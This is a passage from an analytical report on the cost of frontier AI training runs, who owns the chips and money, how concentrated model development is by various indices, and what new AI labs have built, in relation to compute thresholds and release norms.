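Under the assumptions in the table's first row, a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the European Union's threshold for systemic risk, costs about $14 million, and Thinking Machines' Inkling comes to about $15 million. Anyone who can raise $20 million can rent the chips for a run above the threshold, provided the run works the first time. Grok 4 cost about fifty times as much.

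A start-up with $1 billion that spent half of it on a single run could rent 250 million chip-hours at $2 an hour, enough for 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP. This is nearly three-quarters of Grok 4's compute and about 40 per cent of the 9 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch's growth rate implied for the largest run of July 2026. Under the worst assumptions in the table, the same money would buy 9 × 10^25 FLOP, still nine times the European threshold.

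The start-up would need a little over 100,000 chips for 100 days. It would have to rent them, because its entire $1 billion would have bought little more than the hardware for GPT-4, a model from 2023. The run would use half of the money, and the other half has to cover salaries, data, experiments and the cost of serving customers, so a single failed run could put the company out of business.

### Why the final run understates the price of entry

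Developers need experiments and discarded runs to work out what to train. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on R&D compute when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared that spending with their own estimates of what the final training runs had cost, then compared the results with an earlier Epoch estimate for OpenAI.

| Developer | R&D compute over a year | Share spent on final runs |
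|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6 per cent |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3 per cent |
| MiniMax (October 2024 to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6 per cent |

Spending on R&D compute is therefore four to ten times the cost of the final runs. Cottier and colleagues assumed a factor of only 1.2 to 4 for whole projects, based on evidence from GPT-3 and two of its imitators. The ranges are not quite comparable, because a company's yearly spending also includes basic research and abandoned models that nobody would charge to a single release, although a newcomer must pay for its failures too.

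The training costs used to calculate these shares are rough estimates. About 40 per cent of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from one family of video models, whose cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding that family lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2 per cent, close to the others, but this understates the share because the total still includes research spending on video. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

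If most of the expense is exploration, a follower might avoid it by copying what worked for the leaders. Followers that do this should spend less on experiments, relative to final runs, than leaders do, and Denain and Wu checked their data for this pattern. MiniMax's spending fits, and Anthropic has accused the company of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Z.ai's spending does not fit. Three companies are too few to settle the question, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

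If the start-up with $1 billion spent everything on R&D compute and divided it as OpenAI did in 2024, its final run would cost $96 million and reach about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. If it divided the money as MiniMax did, the run would reach 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. It could put half of its capital into one run only if it knew in advance almost exactly what to do.

### DeepSeek's $6 million

In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a technical report on V3, the base model for R1. DeepSeek put the training cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said this excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries, the purchase of the chips, and the further training that turned V3 into R1.

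The number is believable for what it covers. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which requires about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. To do this in the reported chip-hours, each chip would have had to average 3.3 × 10^14 operations a second. That is 22 per cent of the peak speed that Denain and Wu assume for the H800 with the low-precision arithmetic DeepSeek mostly used, and well within their usual range.

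R1 followed in January 2025, and many commentators concluded that if $6 million could buy a model so close to the frontier, cost had never been a real barrier to entry, even though incumbents were spending billions. Investors seem to have taken the idea seriously, as Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value on 27 January.

The argument often compared the cost of DeepSeek's final run with the whole budget of an American company. OpenAI spent about $500 million on final runs for several models in 2024. DeepSeek's figure covers only its final run, so it isn't comparable to OpenAI's $5 billion of R&D compute. If final runs made up the same share of R&D compute at DeepSeek as at the three companies above, the computing behind V3 cost $25 million to $58 million, which is still cheap.

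Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that month in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older. He thought V3 was roughly what one should expect from the usual fall in costs. He also cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. Amodei had an interest in this, as a competitor who was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, but he was right to compare one final training run with another.

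DeepSeek showed that a skilled follower can get near the frontier with a final training run that hundreds of organisations could afford, and the cost of matching an older model keeps falling. This undermines any release norm that relies on expense to keep a known capability scarce. DeepSeek's result is much weaker evidence about who can lead, because its V3 model used under 1 per cent of the training compute of Grok 4, which came out only seven months later.

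### Who has the chips

A new developer with enough money still can't train a frontier model if there are no chips to rent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much hardware the five incumbents used at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers. The unit is the H100-equivalent, which is a chip's peak speed divided by that of an Nvidia H100, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. The last column compares the medians with the 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch thinks were running worldwide.

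| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90 per cent interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11 per cent |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10 per cent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7 per cent |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6 per cent |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4 per cent |

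Together the five had about 38 per cent of the world total, which is itself uncertain. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, but chips take time to install. If installation takes two quarters instead of one, only about 12 million were running, and the five had about half of them. In May, Epoch AI judged that the five probably had less than half.

The figures for Google and Meta are much lower than the amounts their parent companies own. Together, those companies own roughly a third of the world's AI compute. About half of Google's compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outsiders and runs Gemini models for business customers. Meta uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see.

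So some 10 million H100-equivalents belonged to other organisations or were used for other work. A 145-day run on the scale of Grok 4 would occupy 1 per cent of them, so the world has enough chips for one newcomer, or even ten, to try. But few of these chips are idle. According to Epoch, their likely users include weaker language-model developers, people running open-weight models, and companies working on images, biology or robots. A newcomer has to outbid them for many thousands of chips joined by a fast network.

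An incumbent that has fallen behind can rent its spare chips to other developers. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre, and part of a second one, to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. According to Matsuoka, it has also leased capacity to Google and to Reflection AI, a start-up.

The share of compute left for other organisations may shrink. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. As an illustration, Epoch supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20 per cent of the total, and that their compute keeps quadrupling each year while the total triples. Their share would reach 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. Epoch does not predict this, and doubts that chip production could sustain such growth without an economic transformation.

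### Who can pay

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent, so they did not need the $38 billion that a one-gigawatt data centre costs to build, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. But renting at their scale requires large commitments. Anthropic must pay Google at least $114.5 billion between 2026 and 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity, and can leave only if Google breaks the contract. Tom's Hardware puts the total for Anthropic's named deals, which run to 2036, at roughly $800 billion. The Korea Times reports obligations of $518 billion in the coming year alone, which is hard to reconcile with contracts that run for a decade.

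Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that a lack of finance is unlikely to stop the growth of frontier compute soon. That may be right for the leading developers. Anthropic could show its lenders $16.3 billion of revenue from half a year, but a start-up without a product has no comparable revenue to show.

The large cloud companies are the best placed to join the current frontier developers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that they are expected to invest nearly $700 billion in AI in 2026, though some of them are already frontier developers, and some of the money goes to leases and power contracts. Microsoft and Amazon could pay for a frontier run many times over. Epoch does not know how much compute their in-house model developers use, but thinks it could be a lot.

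The two prospectuses cover only small Chinese firms. Alibaba released 11 notable models in 2025 by Stanford's count, more than anyone except OpenAI and Google, and surely has a much bigger budget than MiniMax. Still, China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they depend more on their parent companies, investors or the state.

Governments could pay if they wanted to. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, as in the example of a 145-day run. But governments would also need a team that can use such a centre, and they usually share their machines among many researchers. Universities have neither the machines nor the money. Stanford counted one notable model produced by academia alone in 2025, compared with 87 by industry.

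Cottier and colleagues thought that having few developers at the frontier could make it easier for them to coordinate on responsible development. The budgets below suggest that only the largest runs are limited to a few developers. Nearly every type of organisation in the table can afford a run of 10^25 FLOP. The figures in the last column are based on chips that perform 4 × 10^14 operations a second and cost $2 an hour each.

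| Type of organisation | Budgets | What they could train |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents | OpenAI: about $50 billion for compute in 2026. Anthropic: $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026 | Several runs of Grok 4's size a year, with the research behind them |
| Cloud firms | Nearly $700 billion of investment in 2026, including some incumbents' parent companies | The largest runs, if they choose to use their chips this way |
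| Chinese firms | Z.ai: $216 million of R&D compute in a year. MiniMax: $141 million. Large firms: probably far more | The two small firms: about 2 × 10^25 FLOP a year in final runs |
| Start-ups | $1 billion in the worked example | 7 × 10^25 FLOP if research takes its usual share, 3.6 × 10^26 if half goes into one run |
| States | European Union: €20 billion fund for several computing centres | Runs of Grok 4's size, given a capable team and sole use of a centre |
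| Universities | Usually donated computing, such as the $500,000 worth that Google gave the two Brown students in 2019 | About 4 × 10^23 FLOP for that sum |

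## Counts of developers and measures of concentration

By June 2025, twelve developers had trained models with more than 10^25 FLOP, and perhaps two of them had passed 10^26. Measures of the industry's concentration vary with what they count. One published index has the value that twenty equally large developers would produce, and another has the value that five would produce. Only three companies have held the record for the most capable model since GPT-4.

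### Models and developers above fixed thresholds

In 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing models that were the first trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. The next model of similar size that Epoch AI found was Meena, the 2020 chatbot whose weights Google withheld.

| By | Above 10^23 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2 models, 1 developer | None | None |
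| 2020 | 5 models | None | None |
| 2022 | 32 models | None | None |
| End of 2023 | – | 4 models, 3 developers | None |
| End of 2024 | 127 models, and probably 94 more | 22 models, 11 developers | None |
| Mid-2025 | Probably at least 324 models | 33 models, 12 developers | 2 models, 2 developers |

The first column comes from Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*, except for 2025, which comes from a later Epoch study. The other two come from Epoch AI's June 2025 list of the largest models, sorted by announcement date.

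Little can now be inferred about a developer from the fact that it has trained a model above 10^23 FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour and 40 per cent of an H100's peak speed, a final training run of that size costs about $140,000. Epoch AI reports that more than half of the known models at this scale came from the United States and a quarter from China, while the European Union produced 45.

The number of developers with models trained on more than 10^25 FLOP jumped in 2024 and then almost stopped growing. Eleven more models passed that threshold in the first half of 2025, but Huawei was the only new developer. The five incumbents trained 23 of the 33 models: eight by OpenAI, six by Google, five by Anthropic and two each by Meta and xAI. Mistral, Inflection and Z.ai trained two each, and ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia and the oil company Saudi Aramco trained one each. Alibaba probably joined them in September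 2025 with Qwen3-Max, as did Thinking Machines in 2026 if the rough estimate for Inkling is right.

DeepSeek is not on the list. Training its V3 model took about a third of the threshold compute, and Epoch AI estimates that even DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026, was just below the threshold at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The June 2025 list therefore includes a model from an oil company but not the Chinese model that had come close to the frontier five months earlier.

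Many of the 33 estimates are also imprecise. Epoch rates only nine of them as high-precision, mostly because the developer published the number of parameters and the amount of training data. None of the nine is for a model by OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, although these companies trained 19 of the models on the list.

Epoch estimated the compute of several language models that had not disclosed it from their benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fitted a curve relating compute to score using models whose compute it knew, then read off the compute that matched the undisclosed model's score. Its final estimate was the median across benchmarks. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and sometimes by a factor of five. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which is above the threshold, though the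 model's actual compute of 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP was below it.

The method does not work for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which gain part of their score from extra computation while answering. For these and for video models, Epoch judged training compute from the quality of the results and the hardware the developer owned. It could not rule out that another 22 models had passed 10^25 FLOP.

### Epoch's projection to 2030

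In May 2025 Epoch AI projected how many notable models would pass each threshold by 2030. A model is notable if it is highly cited, expensive, widely used, state of the art or historically important. Epoch counts each new training run once, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count as a single model.

The projection begins with the largest run of each year:

compute ≈ spending on hardware × operations per second per dollar × length of the run

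At the start of 2025, Epoch estimated that the hardware for the largest run cost about $3 billion. At $36,000 per chip, the middle of Epoch's range, that is enough for about 83,000 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second for 100 days, the run uses about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP.

Epoch then estimates how the year's other models compare with the largest. From 2010 to 2024, a few models clustered near the top each year, and many more used a small fraction of the compute. Epoch keeps this pattern but adjusts it so that a chosen number of models use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. It then samples models from the adjusted pattern, one for each model it expects developers to publish that year, and counts those above the threshold.

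The three scenarios differ in spending, in the total number of models and in how many come near the largest run.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models published in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models above a tenth of the largest run in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
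| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the median scenario, past trends continue. In the conservative scenario, companies finish the data centres they were already building and then stop increasing their spending, and only one or two developers can sustain even that level. In the aggressive scenario, investors spend heavily because they expect AI to automate much of the economy soon.

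The spending figures involve much judgement. Epoch chose them to roughly match the average forecast of 13 of its staff. It had first assumed about $300 billion for 2030 in the median scenario and $2 trillion in the aggressive one, but lowered both because they implied unrealistic electricity demand.

Epoch checked its approach by withholding recent data. Using data up to 2022, it predicted the number of new models in 2024 above each of four high thresholds and was off by five models on average. Using data up to 2019, it was off by 8.5, which is decent for a five-year forecast that began before GPT-3. However, the check extended the trend in training compute directly, so it did not test the assumptions about spending.

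In the sensitivity analysis, the projected number of models above 10^26 FLOP at first depends strongly on how many models use nearly as much compute as the largest training run. By 2030 this hardly matters, because 10^26 FLOP will be average for a notable model. There could therefore be hundreds of models above the threshold whether three or fifty developers were competing near the top.

The projection also counts models rather than developers, and one company can release several models a year. Epoch left forecasting the number of developers to future work. The average number of models above 10^25 FLOP per developer rose from 1.3 at the end of 2023 to 2.8 in mid-2025, so the number of developers with models above 10^26 FLOP will probably grow much more slowly than the number of such models.

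### What has happened since the projection

The median projection was ten models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026. On Epoch's estimates, four models from that period exceed this threshold: xAI's Grok-3 and Grok 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and, speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-4.5 exceeds it only on a revised figure. Epoch estimated its training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in June 2025, but *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), an economic study of AI service prices, gives 3.8 × 10^26 based on later Epoch data.

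Developers may actually have trained fewer very large models than the trend implied. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how reports of diminishing returns from bigger pretraining runs spread in late 2024, and how many people saw the disappointing GPT-4.5 as confirmation. GPT-5 came out six months after GPT-4.5 and was much more capable, but Epoch's speculative estimate of its training compute is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a sixth of the revised figure for GPT-4.5. The projection assumed that developers would keep spending their growing budgets on bigger training runs.

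Secrecy could also explain the shortfall. Epoch extrapolated from models whose training compute it could estimate, and it can now do this for fewer of the important ones. Its table of capability scores up to June 2026 has no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Meta's Muse Spark. The median projection was exactly right if six of the closed models released in 2025 passed 10^26 FLOP without outsiders knowing.

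### Concentration indices

Economists have applied the HHI to several things that people loosely call the AI market.

| What the shares measure | Date | HHI | Equal-sized participants that would give the same HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models released, by developer (Akimitsu) | 2025 | About 490 | 20 |
| Models above 10^25 FLOP, by developer (calculated from Epoch's list) | Up to June 2025 | About 1,370 | 7 |
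| Use through OpenRouter, by developer (Akimitsu) | July 2026 | 1,149 | 9 |
| Cloud computing revenue, by company (Akimitsu) | 2025 | 1,410 | 7 |
| Inference services, by provider (Du) | Early 2023 | 4,558 | 2.2 |
| Inference services, by provider (Du) | Early 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 |
| Downloads of open models, by developer (Longpre and colleagues) | 2021 | About 3,000 | 3 |
| Models released, by country (Akimitsu) | 2023 | 2,977 | 3.4 |
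| Models released, by country (Akimitsu) | January to July 2026 | 5,539 | 1.8 |

The lowest figure, an HHI of 490, comes from Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the whole supply chain from minerals to models. It covers 164 models from 2025 that Akimitsu calls frontier models, but they can hardly all have been at the frontier. Stanford counted only 87 notable models from industry that year, and Epoch AI, whose data Akimitsu used, has used "frontier" only for the top five models by training compute at the time of release, or the top ten in another edition. The HHI of 490 therefore mainly reflects the large number of organisations that release models of some kind. The same formula gives about 1,370 for the 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and 3,750 for the four apparently above 10^26, though four models are too few for the number to mean much.

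The HHI is higher by country than by developer, because combining several developers into one participant can only raise the sum of squares. The 2026 value of 5,539 rests on 23 models, and Akimitsu calls it provisional. A split of 16, six and one models among three countries would give that value, and reassigning a single model from the first country to the second would lower it by about 340 points. The 2025 figures are a better guide because they cover a full year. China released 79 of that year's 164 models and the United States 68, which gives an HHI of between 4,000 and 4,200. That is well above the 2023 value, so concentration by country did increase.

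#### Use and sales

OpenRouter passes requests from software developers on to models from many companies. In July 2026 the largest model developer accounted for 19 per cent of use on the service, and no other reached 16 per cent. These figures exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Google. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) decided against using OpenRouter as a source in *Economies of Open Intelligence* because it has a limited range of models and users, and its figures favour models that are not available through an API elsewhere. The true concentration of use is therefore probably higher than 1,149.

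Du tried to measure the market for inference (running trained models for customers) and found that the HHI fell by 54 per cent in three years. OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 per cent, DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13 per cent within 18 months, and the combined share of the four largest providers fell from about 95 to 81 per cent.

Du describes the market as "moderately concentrated" since early 2025 because its HHI has fallen below 2,500, the threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2010 US merger guidelines. The 2023 guidelines lowered that threshold to 1,800, so by the current standard the market was still highly concentrated in early 2026, at 2,086. The HHI has fallen whichever threshold is used, but the continued high concentration weakens Du's conclusion that the market is correcting itself and that competition authorities can worry less.

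The shares behind it are less reliable. Du had no data on how much each provider sold, so he used substitutes. He gives DeepSeek a share of 13 per cent, more than a third of OpenAI's, which is hard to reconcile with what companies earn. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the total AI revenue of China's six leading AI companies at only about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. Du's shares may be closer to shares of use than of revenue.

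#### Downloads of open models

Longpre and colleagues had access to the full download records of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, from June 2020 to August 2025. They analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models. To exclude automatic downloads, they counted each user at most once a day per model and, for most comparisons over time, ignored models more than a year old.

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of downloads. In 2021, the HHI was around 3,000 by developer and 6,000 by country. (The paper gives these values in the opposite order, presumably by mistake, since the index by country cannot be lower than the index by developer.) Concentration fell after the release of Stable Diffusion, when thousands of hobbyists began publishing their own versions of it. It rose again in 2025, as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together took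 14 per cent of downloads of recent models.

These figures are weak evidence of who can train a large model. The most downloaded publisher of the past year, with 16 per cent of downloads, was a community that converts other developers' models into more convenient formats. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, about a quarter as many as the largest GPT-2. The figures exclude closed models, so OpenAI's share comes from small open models such as its speech recogniser Whisper.

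#### Why the measures disagree

These measures differ widely for Chinese developers. They released 48 per cent of the models in Akimitsu's 2025 sample and had about 66 per cent of the use on OpenRouter in July 2026. In the year to August 2025 they had 17 per cent of downloads of recent models on Hugging Face, where unaffiliated individuals and international groups account for more than half. Their revenue is small compared with that of the American leaders. A company can release many models that few people use, or give away a popular one and earn nothing from it. Computing power is distributed differently again, with the five incumbents using around 38 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025.

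Akimitsu concludes that the serious concentration is among suppliers. Three companies make all the high-bandwidth memory for AI chips, which gives an HHI of 4,174. Advanced chip packaging has an HHI of 8,100, and the figure for machines that print the most advanced chips is 10,000 because only ASML makes them. These suppliers can limit how many large training runs take place, but they don't decide what happens to a model afterwards.

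### Who has held the record

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from over 50 benchmarks into one number. After its release in March 2023, GPT-4 led the index for 352 days. By June 2026, Epoch AI had counted 17 more leading models, which held the lead for a median of about seven weeks.

Three developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made all of these models. The leading model changed often, largely because OpenAI kept surpassing its own models. OpenAI took the lead from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in September 2024, and after that o1 replaced o1-mini, GPT-5 replaced o3-pro, and GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5. Google led for a few weeks from March 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and for 23 days from November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro.

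Many of the leads were tiny. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both released models that beat the previous record, and their scores differ by 0.3 points. That June, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by one point. GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead again in a later edition of Epoch's table, by 161.3 to 161.0, because Epoch recalculates old scores when it adds new benchmarks. The uncertainty range for each model spans more than ten points. If a model had to be clearly ahead to count as the new leader, there would be fewer leaders and each would lead for longer, but this would not add a fourth developer.

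xAI has never held the record, although it trained two of the largest models by known compute. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and scored 147.1 in July 2025, when o3-pro was ahead. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed that score nine months later, at 149.7, with about a fiftieth of the compute.

### Which count matters for release norms

A rule about abilities that no model has shown before mainly concerns the companies whose models set capability records. Evidence since 2023 suggests there are three such companies. Which one leads at a given moment matters less, because any of them might be the first to find a dangerous ability.

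A rule about a known ability has to cover every developer that can reach it, and Epoch's table gives a rough count of them. In October 2025, GPT-5 Pro held the record with 150.5 points. By June 2026, at least seven developers had a model above that score: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot. xAI was just below it. The exact number is uncertain because some of the seven passed by only a few points. A model with a high overall score may also still be poor at the particular task that worries people.

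Z.ai and Moonshot had released their models with open weights, and one such release is enough to end a restriction that the other developers have kept. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is a poor measure of this risk because small developers hardly affect the index.

Benchmark scores come late, because outsiders can usually test a model only once its developer has given somebody access. Training compute could in principle give earlier warning, because a developer knows roughly how much a run will use before starting it. But when the developer keeps that number secret, outsiders have to infer it from the finished model's scores, often after the developer has made its decision about release. Epoch's database also contains only announced models, so a similar count made in mid-2021 would have missed DeepMind's Gopher.

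## New organisations and what they train

By the widest count, more than a hundred start-ups have raised money since 2024 to build AI models. Very few are known to have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Most of the others train smaller models, adapt other organisations' models, or look for methods that need less data or fewer chips.

### What an entrant can train

Entrants do four kinds of work, and some companies have moved from one to another.

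1. *Training from scratch at frontier scale.* The developer starts with random parameters rather than someone else's weights.
2. *Training from scratch at a smaller scale.* The process is the same, but the final run may cost a hundredth as much.
3. *Continuing to train someone else's open-weight model.* The developer downloads the weights and trains them further on its own data. Even rich companies do this. The weekly newsletter by thezvi, *AI #190*, mentions a Microsoft model based on Qwen 3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba.
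4. *Pursuing a different method*, in the hope of needing much less data or compute.

A company that trains models from scratch can release a capability regardless of what other developers publish. A company that adapts open weights usually can't go far beyond the model it started from, so a norm that restrained the developers who publish weights would also restrain it.

xAI is the only company founded since the start of 2023 that has trained at frontier scale and continued to do so. Elon Musk founded it in March 2023, and less than two years later it released Grok-3. Two other start-ups came within a factor of ten of the largest run for a while. Inflection said that Inflection-2, from November 2023, took about 10^25 FLOP, roughly half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Mistral Large 2, from July 2024, took about 2 × 10^25 by Epoch's estimate, when the largest known run had used about 5 × 10^25.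 If the largest run of July 2026 used 9 × 10^26 FLOP, as Epoch's growth rate implies, a start-up would have needed 9 × 10^25 to be as close, and none outside the incumbents is known to have used that much.

### How many neolabs there are

According to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, The Economist counted 29 neolabs that had started within two years and raised a total of $23 billion. Fewer than 35 per cent had released a commercial product. Sina Tech's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026) reports that Leonis Capital, a venture capital firm, counted 119 neolabs that had raised $94.3 billion since 2024. Radical Ventures, another investor, counts over 40 neolabs and $40 billion raised in three years.

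The average neolab raised about $790 million in both The Economist's count and Leonis's, so the totals differ only because Leonis included four times as many companies. Leonis's list covers robotics, drug discovery, military systems and software for mathematical proof. It also includes Mistral, which is older than The Economist's two-year limit.

Leonis sorted the companies by how much it costs to test their research and how quickly they could sell the results. The largest group has 60 companies, whose research is expensive to test and whose results would be slow to sell. It includes both laboratories that aim at superintelligence and makers of humanoid robots. Another 24 companies also do research that is expensive to test, but they could sell a successful result quickly. They include developers of frontier models and makers of autonomous weapons systems. Neither number shows how many companies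 train large language models. Only 16 of the 119 companies have disclosed any revenue.

Investors also have reasons to use a wide definition. Radical Ventures, for example, co-led the first funding round of Discovery Loop, one of the neolabs described below. Individual companies' announcements about their finances and models are better evidence, although much of this information reaches the public through the press or unnamed sources.

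### What the best-known neolabs have built

Seven prominent neolabs have raised over $18 billion between them. More than $10 billion of this went to three that have not announced a large model.

| Neolab | Money raised | Main model of its own | Training compute | Backing from Nvidia or large developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | $2 billion | Inkling, July 2026 | About 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | Nvidia (money and chips) |
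| Reflection AI | About $4.7 billion | Beam, October 2026 | 3.3 × 10^24 in pretraining, perhaps 10^25 in total | Nvidia (money), SpaceX (chips) |
| Mirendil | $1.2 billion | Mirendil-Base, October 2026 | At most about 7 × 10^24 | Google (money and cloud computing), Nvidia (money) |
| Arcee | At least $150 million in its latest round | Trinity Large | About 1.3 × 10^24 | Microsoft's venture fund |
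| Safe Superintelligence | $8 billion | None announced | Unknown | Nvidia (money and chips), earlier Google (chips) |
| Flapping Airplanes | $1.18 billion | None announced | Unknown | Google's venture fund, reportedly Nvidia |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion | None announced | Unknown | Alphabet, Google's parent company (money) |

#### Training from scratch with less

Thinking Machines is the only one of the seven whose published figures imply that a model used more than 10^25 FLOP in pretraining alone. The company has had trouble keeping staff and raising more money. Two co-founders left for OpenAI in January 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’*. In late 2025 it tried to raise money at a $50 billion valuation, about four times its previous one, but Sina Tech reports that the round never closed. Its next model, Inkling 2 Small, came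 out in November 2026. It uses 17 billion parameters at a time, compared with Inkling's 41 billion, but the company says it scores far higher on a widely used capabilities index, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*.

Two former DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded Reflection AI in 2024, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models*. The company began with tools for automating software development. It published the weights of Beam, its first open model, on 16 October 2026, according to Marshall (2026), *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*. Beam uses 23 billion parameters for each token, and Mynavi News' *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む* (2026) gives its pretraining data as 23.8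 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six FLOP per active parameter per token, pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Beam probably used more compute in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. According to Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026), the reinforcement learning stage used about 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips for four weeks, or 7.1 million chip-hours. Each chip has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second. If the chips reached 10 per cent of that, the stage took 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP, twice as much as pretraining, and the total is just under 10^25. Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning reaches between 1 and 20 per cent of peak speed, which would put the total between 3.9 × 10^24 and 1.6 × 10^25. So it is unclear whether Beam passed the threshold, even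 though Reflection has been unusually open about how it trained the model.

Arcee reached a similar number of parameters with much less money. Before 2025 it adapted other developers' models. Its chief executive told Fortune that it then staked the company's future on training its own, when it had $30 million in the bank. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for each token, and Arcee says it trained on 17 trillion tokens, which implies about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Dina (2026) explains in *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* that the widely quoted cost of $20 million covers Arcee's entire 2025 line-up, including salaries and data. With these models, Arcee is trying to catch up with Z.ai's GLM Flash, not with OpenAI or Anthropic.

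Mirendil launched in June 2026 with a team from Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In October it said that one researcher, working with AI agents, had pretrained Mirendil-Base from scratch in three and a half months for less than $10 million in compute. *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (Rojas, 2026) says that this sum includes small experiments and the cost of running the agents. Even if all of it had gone into the final run, it would have bought only about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming $2 per chip-hour and 40 per cent of an H100's peak speed.

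杨 (2026) reports in *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队* that Mirendil used only public data, without distillation or synthetic text. The company measured how well Mirendil-Base predicted code from seven software projects outside the training data, and only Kimi K3 did better among the models it compared. The test was narrow, Mirendil ran it itself, and the model had not yet gone through post-training. Whether the method works at larger scale should become clearer soon, because Mirendil is training two bigger versions and had finished 80 per cent of one by late October.

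If one person with agents can do the work of a pretraining team, expertise will be less of an obstacle to entry. In Cottier's study of GPT-3, expertise ranked second among the obstacles, after compute. Leonis thinks only a few thousand people in the world can credibly lead a training run near the frontier. But Mirendil's agent platform runs models from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, so this route to independence depends partly on what the incumbents sell.

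#### Looking for a different method

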